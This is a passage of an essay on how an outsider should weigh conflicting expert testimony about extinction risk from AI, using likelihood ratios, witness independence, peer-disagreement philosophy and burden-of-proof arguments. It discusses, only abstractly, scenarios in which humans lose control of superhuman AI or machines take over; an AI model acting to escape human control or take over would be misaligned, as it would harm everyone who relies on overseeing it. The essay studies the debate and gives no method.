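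Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the experts reached their opinions independently. If the two experts who gave warnings relied on much the same evidence, their combined ratio might be 2.5 instead of 4. If each sceptic would have dissented almost regardless of the truth, each one's dissent would be weaker evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 0.8.

| Assumption | Warners together | Sceptics together | New odds | Probability that the danger is serious |
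|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four count in full | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Warners share their evidence | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 13.5% |
| Sceptics would have dissented almost regardless | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Both of these weaknesses | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 29% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that the same four opinions can raise or lower a person's estimate, depending on how the experts came to hold them. The starting point matters even more. Somebody who began at 1 in 1,000 would end between about 0.06 and 0.26 per cent on the same assumptions, so four witnesses of this quality cannot bring a doubter and a believer to similar estimates. It is also easy to count testimony twice, as when a person whose 20 per cent already reflects having heard Hinton on the news multiplies it by Hinton's ratio.

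### Interests, fixed views and selection

A financial interest makes one answer more likely whatever the truth is. Suppose a disinterested sceptic would have a 30 per cent chance of dissenting if the danger were serious and a 60 per cent chance if it were not, a ratio of 0.5. If the sceptic had a company that regulation would hurt, those chances might rise to 72 and 90 per cent. The ratio would then be 0.8, making the dissent weaker evidence against the danger even if the sceptic is sincere. Goldman gives the example of an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in one type of lawsuit and whose future work depends on testifying strongly in the current case. The same discount applies to LeCun and Ng, who have had business reasons to oppose regulation, and to warners whose salaries or grants depend on the danger being taken seriously.

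Fixed views are harder to weigh as evidence. LeCun published his main argument in 2019, so anyone could have predicted what he would say in 2023. That does not make his opinion worthless. The philosopher Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that this kind of prediction has to set aside what the person is already known to have concluded. The value of LeCun's opinion depends on whether he would have formed it in the first place if the danger had been serious. His later statements add something only if alarming evidence would have changed his mind, and he has named no result that would. An outsider should therefore count LeCun once, however many interviews he gives, and also count Russell once, since he was making his own argument in 2019.

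Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt's account of the Munk Debate, Bengio said he had believed superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. People who change their opinions when the evidence changes are usually better witnesses. But the speed of progress surprised both men, so their change of mind is good evidence that AI may soon exceed human ability, and much weaker evidence that people would fail to control it.

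Cho told VentureBeat that there were "just too many letters" and that he did not know why people signed their names "so lightly". If he was right about his colleagues, some signatures may not reflect considered opinions, and a list of several hundred names is weaker evidence than it appears.

News coverage creates a further problem. Machine learning has many thousands of researchers, so a few eminent ones would probably reject the warnings whether or not the danger was serious, and reporters looking for a critic would find them. The fact that a famous researcher disagrees, or is afraid, therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 on its own. Witnesses chosen before anyone knows their opinions are more informative. The Turing laureates of 2018 and 2024 roughly meet this condition, since they won for technical work, and they split three to two in favour of the warning. If each supporter has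 a ratio of 2 and each opponent a ratio of one half, their testimony would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 33 per cent. But five people is a tiny sample, and they did not form their opinions independently.

### Dissent about something else

Some well-known dissent hardly bears on the probability of extinction. In the VentureBeat interview, Cho mentioned a possible rogue AI alongside nuclear weapons and climate change, and said that "of course they can be dangerous". He was disappointed that a Senate hearing had produced no proposals about AI's immediate harms or benefits. Someone could share that disappointment and still think extinction quite likely, so the likelihood ratio for his testimony should be near 1. It would be lower only if he meant that the danger was small when he called stories of AI killing everyone "incorrect".

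Bender and Gebru's complaint about priorities should be treated the same way. But their belief that LLMs lack understanding bears on what the machines will be able to do, so it deserves some weight on that point.

Sutton's testimony might support part of the warning, because he disagrees with those who gave it mainly about whether it would be bad for machines to take over from humans. Someone who trusts his technical judgement should become more confident that humans will lose control. LeCun, Sutton, Cho and Bender all reject the talk of extinction, but only LeCun has clearly said that the danger is negligible.

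### Witnesses who depend on one another

A second witness can add no evidence even when they follow the first less blindly than the guru's followers do in Goldman's example. Suppose a colleague has an 80 per cent chance of adopting an expert's opinion whether it is true or false. The colleague's agreement then adds no evidence that the opinion is true, and the same would hold if the chance were 40 per cent. A second witness helps only if they are less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right. That can happen if the second person reaches the conclusion by a separate route, as another eyewitness does, or if they listen to the first person's reasons, think of objections the first had missed, and find that those objections fail.

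Barnett gives the example of two students who each answer five out of six logic questions correctly. For somebody with no other information, one student's answer has an 83 per cent chance of being right. The chance rises to 96 per cent if the other student independently agrees, but stays at 83 per cent if the other student always copies.

This problem can arise even when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of chickens by the same method, which is right 90 per cent of the time. If they never misapply it, their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's, even if they have never met. In a milder case, students share a teacher who explains some topics badly, so they tend to get the same questions wrong.

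Hinton and Bengio are more like these students than like a guru and a follower. They helped develop the same technology, and the same few products alarmed them at about the same time. If GPT-4's fluency led Hinton to overestimate how close machines were to human ability, it could easily have misled Bengio too, so a joint ratio of 2.5 may be more realistic than 4. The discount should be smaller on the question of control, because Bengio had taken part in the 2019 argument between LeCun and Russell and knew the objections before he issued his own warning. Barnett makes the general point that two people's opinions may be dependent on one question and independent on another.

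Russell's testimony probably adds more to Hinton's than Bengio's does, because Russell's argument about the coffee robot applies to any machine that pursues a goal and does not rely on the success of ChatGPT. Barto's signature is also useful evidence, because he worked on reinforcement learning and his closest collaborator, Sutton, came to a different conclusion.

Some of the dissent is more informative because the field is close-knit. Barnett cites another philosopher's suggestion that a dissenting opinion matters to the extent that it is surprising. LeCun had more reason than most people to share Hinton and Bengio's views, so his disagreement in 2019 is more informative to an outsider than a stranger's would have been.

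The philosopher Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are always worthless, and thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a student who copies a neighbour's answer, but only after checking that the neighbour is good at logic. The copied answer is then some evidence that the neighbour passed the check. Similarly, when a researcher signs a statement because Hinton did, the signature may be evidence that someone who knows the field trusts Hinton's judgement. Barnett replies that the student is not completely dependent on the neighbour, because the check might have gone the other way. On either account, such a researcher's signature is some evidence, but the hundredth signature of this kind adds much less than the first.

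Counting the researchers on each side is therefore a poor way to settle the matter. Goldman points out that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. A majority of AI researchers on either side would count most as evidence if its members had thought about the question separately, but many survey respondents had hardly thought about it.

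### Sceptics who contradict one another

LeCun trusts engineers to keep superhuman machines obedient, while Melanie Mitchell doubts that such machines are anywhere near.

Two separate reasons are better than one, because the danger is real only if both fail. Suppose an outsider gives a 50 per cent chance that nobody will build such machines this century, and an 80 per cent chance that engineers will keep them safe if they are built. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, which is lower than either reason would give alone. LeCun and Mitchell also have different skills, and Barnett shows that people who seldom make the same mistakes can be even better witnesses together than independent ones. If his two students were each right five times out of six but never both wrong on the same question, any answer they agreed on would have to be correct.

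But LeCun's testimony also partly undermines Mitchell's reason. Anyone who trusts him about the safety of future machines should also give weight to his view that they are coming, which Hinton shares. Suppose his testimony halves the odds that nobody will build them, which lowers that probability from 50 to 33 per cent. Suppose it also doubles the odds that engineers will keep them safe, from 4:1 to 8:1, so that the chance of failure falls from 20 to 11 per cent. The chance of disaster then falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent (0.67 × 0.11). An outsider who counted only the reassuring half of his testimony would get under 6 per cent.

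A commenter on the LessWrong post *False Majorities* wrote that when people give opposing arguments for the same conclusion, somebody is probably rationalising. But they may be rationalising an intuition that years of study have improved, so the shared conclusion still has some weight. That seems fair to LeCun and Mitchell, who have both thought about intelligence for decades. An outsider should take notice if neither finds extinction plausible. Still, an intuition cannot support a figure as precise as one in 100 million.

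Von Wendt speculated that Mitchell's complete dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate on stage, which might have appealed to people who were unsure. If he was right, the contrast made the pair more persuasive to some of the audience without adding any evidence.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers have also asked what two equally qualified people should do when they have the same evidence and disagree. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Christensen thinks that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He also thinks that if two weather forecasters with equal records put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 per cent,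 each should move towards the other's estimate.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal-weight view, which holds that you should give the verdict of someone who judges as well as you do the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging close horse races. If you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed about which horse won, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without learning who won any of the races. Elga finds that absurd, and concludes that you should never have favoured your own verdict.

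On this view, a researcher who puts the risk at 10 per cent and an equally qualified one who puts it near zero should both end up at about 5 per cent. That compromise settles the public argument in the warner's favour, because a 5 per cent risk still justifies the warning and is too high for the sceptic to call negligible.

However, Elga's view applies only to people who regard each other as peers, meaning that before thinking the question through, they would expect to be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann has never thought Beth a reliable judge of such questions. LeCun and Hinton similarly disagree about what LLMs understand and how dangerous AI companies' products could become, so each may reasonably decline to treat the other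 as a peer on extinction risk. An outsider with no settled opinion on those questions has less reason to favour either man.

Elga also discusses disagreements in which the other person's answer seems crazy. If you think your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you can usually trust your own sum. LeCun, who has called the fear of extinction "preposterous", might say Hinton's answer is crazy in the same way. But Elga adds that you can lose this reason to trust your own answer if your friend finds it just as crazy and each of you has had to back down about half the time in the past. Many warners, in turn, find LeCun's confidence absurd.

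In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Thomas Kelly rejects the equal-weight view and defends what he calls the total-evidence view, on which a person should weigh both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a correct proof, but one colleague after another declares it faulty. The mathematician should become less confident, but the proof is still evidence. As more people give independent opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. Opinions that people have picked up from their teachers or from one another have less of this effect.

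Elga and Christensen would have an outsider trust LeCun and Bengio equally unless there is some reason, independent of the dispute, to trust one of them more. Kelly would have the outsider also weigh any argument he or she can follow. Most people can follow the arithmetic of the coffee robot and LeCun's reply that a penalty for hurting someone would change the result. Someone who can follow neither has only the testimony, and in that case the two views hardly differ. Because AI researchers influence one another so much, Kelly's view gives arguments more weight here than it would in a field of isolated experts.

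I do not expect philosophers to settle which view is right. Weatherson (2013) notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal-weight view. A person who accepts the view therefore has to become less confident in it on learning that equally good philosophers reject it.

### Two ways to split the difference

There is more than one midpoint between two probabilities. Take Tegmark's 10 per cent from the Munk Debate. LeCun gave no number there, but Tegmark's figure for the asteroid risk, one in 100 million, can stand in for one. The ordinary average of the two is about 5 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is far smaller:

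√(0.1 × 0.00000001) ≈ 0.00003

That is about 3 in 100,000, roughly 1/1,600 of the ordinary average. With eight billion people alive, the ordinary average implies 400 million expected deaths, and the smaller figure implies about 250,000.

The ordinary average barely depends on how small the smaller number is. If LeCun's figure were 1 in 1,000, the average would still be about 5 per cent, whereas the geometric mean would rise to 1 per cent. The geometric mean has the opposite fault, since one extremely confident person can lower it as far as they like. A single estimate of zero makes it zero, even if a thousand other experts say 10 per cent.

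The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the two experts is right but has no idea which. A 50 per cent chance that the risk is 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that it is almost zero, give an overall risk of about 5 per cent. The geometric mean suits cases where both experts are estimating the same quantity and are likely to be wrong by some multiple, as when people guess the number of stars in a galaxy. Tegmark and LeCun seem closer to the first case, because they disagree about how the world works. Nobody has a record of reliably telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100 million, which is another reason not to let the smaller figure dominate. But the ordinary average can be unfair too, since one person who says 100 per cent raises it to 10 per cent even if nine others say zero.

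Both methods also ignore how the experts formed their opinions. Barnett's two students average 83 per cent whether they worked separately or one copied the other, but if they worked separately, their agreement should raise the figure to 96 per cent. The LessWrong essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of two pieces of evidence that would separately justify probabilities of 90 per cent and 9 per cent. Those figures alone don't determine what probability the two justify together, because that depends on how they are related. Elga says that even the equal-weight view does not generally call for simple averaging.

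### The burden of proof

Sceptics who call the risk negligible have a harder case to make than the warners, because they have to show that it is extremely small, while the warners have to show only that it is too large to ignore. Tegmark relied on this difference at the Munk Debate when he said that his side was arguing only that the risk was not zero. A commenter on von Wendt's post who thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points accused Tegmark of reversing the burden of proof.

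The reader had a point, because people who announce a danger normally have to provide the evidence for it. But a confident sceptic has made a claim too, and it leaves very little room for error. If an estimate of 10 per cent is ten times too high, the true risk is 1 per cent, and most people would still want something done about it. Now suppose that a sceptic has an argument that puts the risk at one in 100 million. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a mistake, and that the risk would be 5 per cent if it did. The total risk is then at least

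0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000, which is 50,000 times the sceptic's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Many sceptics say only that they see no good evidence of a large danger, which is a weaker claim than saying there is good evidence that the danger is tiny. Ng took this position in June 2023 when he asked how AI could cause extinction. Someone who holds it does not have to defend an estimate of one in 100 million, and can fairly ask the warners to explain their own estimates.

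The sceptics' best reply is that unsupported small probabilities should not drive policy. It is easy to imagine catastrophes, such as Ng's hostile aliens, that nobody can prove are impossible. Another reader of von Wendt's post accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but objected that this shows only what is possible. The reader wrote that infinite computation may be possible in the same loose sense, and that people are right not to devote many resources to it.

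Large stakes make the problem worse. If somebody invents a small probability of extinction and multiplies it by eight billion lives, the result may look alarming, but it is no more reliable than the invented probability. Somebody else could invent an equal probability that delaying AI will lead to human extinction, since AI might help people stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. The two estimates would cancel out, leaving a government with no guidance on what to do.

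This reply is convincing against anyone who argues only that extinction cannot be ruled out, as Tegmark at times came close to doing. It is less convincing against Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who describe how the danger could arise. Their estimates may be poorly supported, but they are not small, and neither is the 5 per cent that the typical surveyed researcher gave. Poor support is no reason to assume that the true figure is close to zero.

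How much proof people warning of extinction need depends partly on what they are asking for. Christensen describes two doctors who have the same evidence about a gravely ill patient. One puts the probability of a particular diagnosis at 65 per cent and the other at 35 per cent, and the treatment for it is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to order the treatment while admitting that the colleague's opinion is just as reasonable. The doctors could agree much more easily to run another test.
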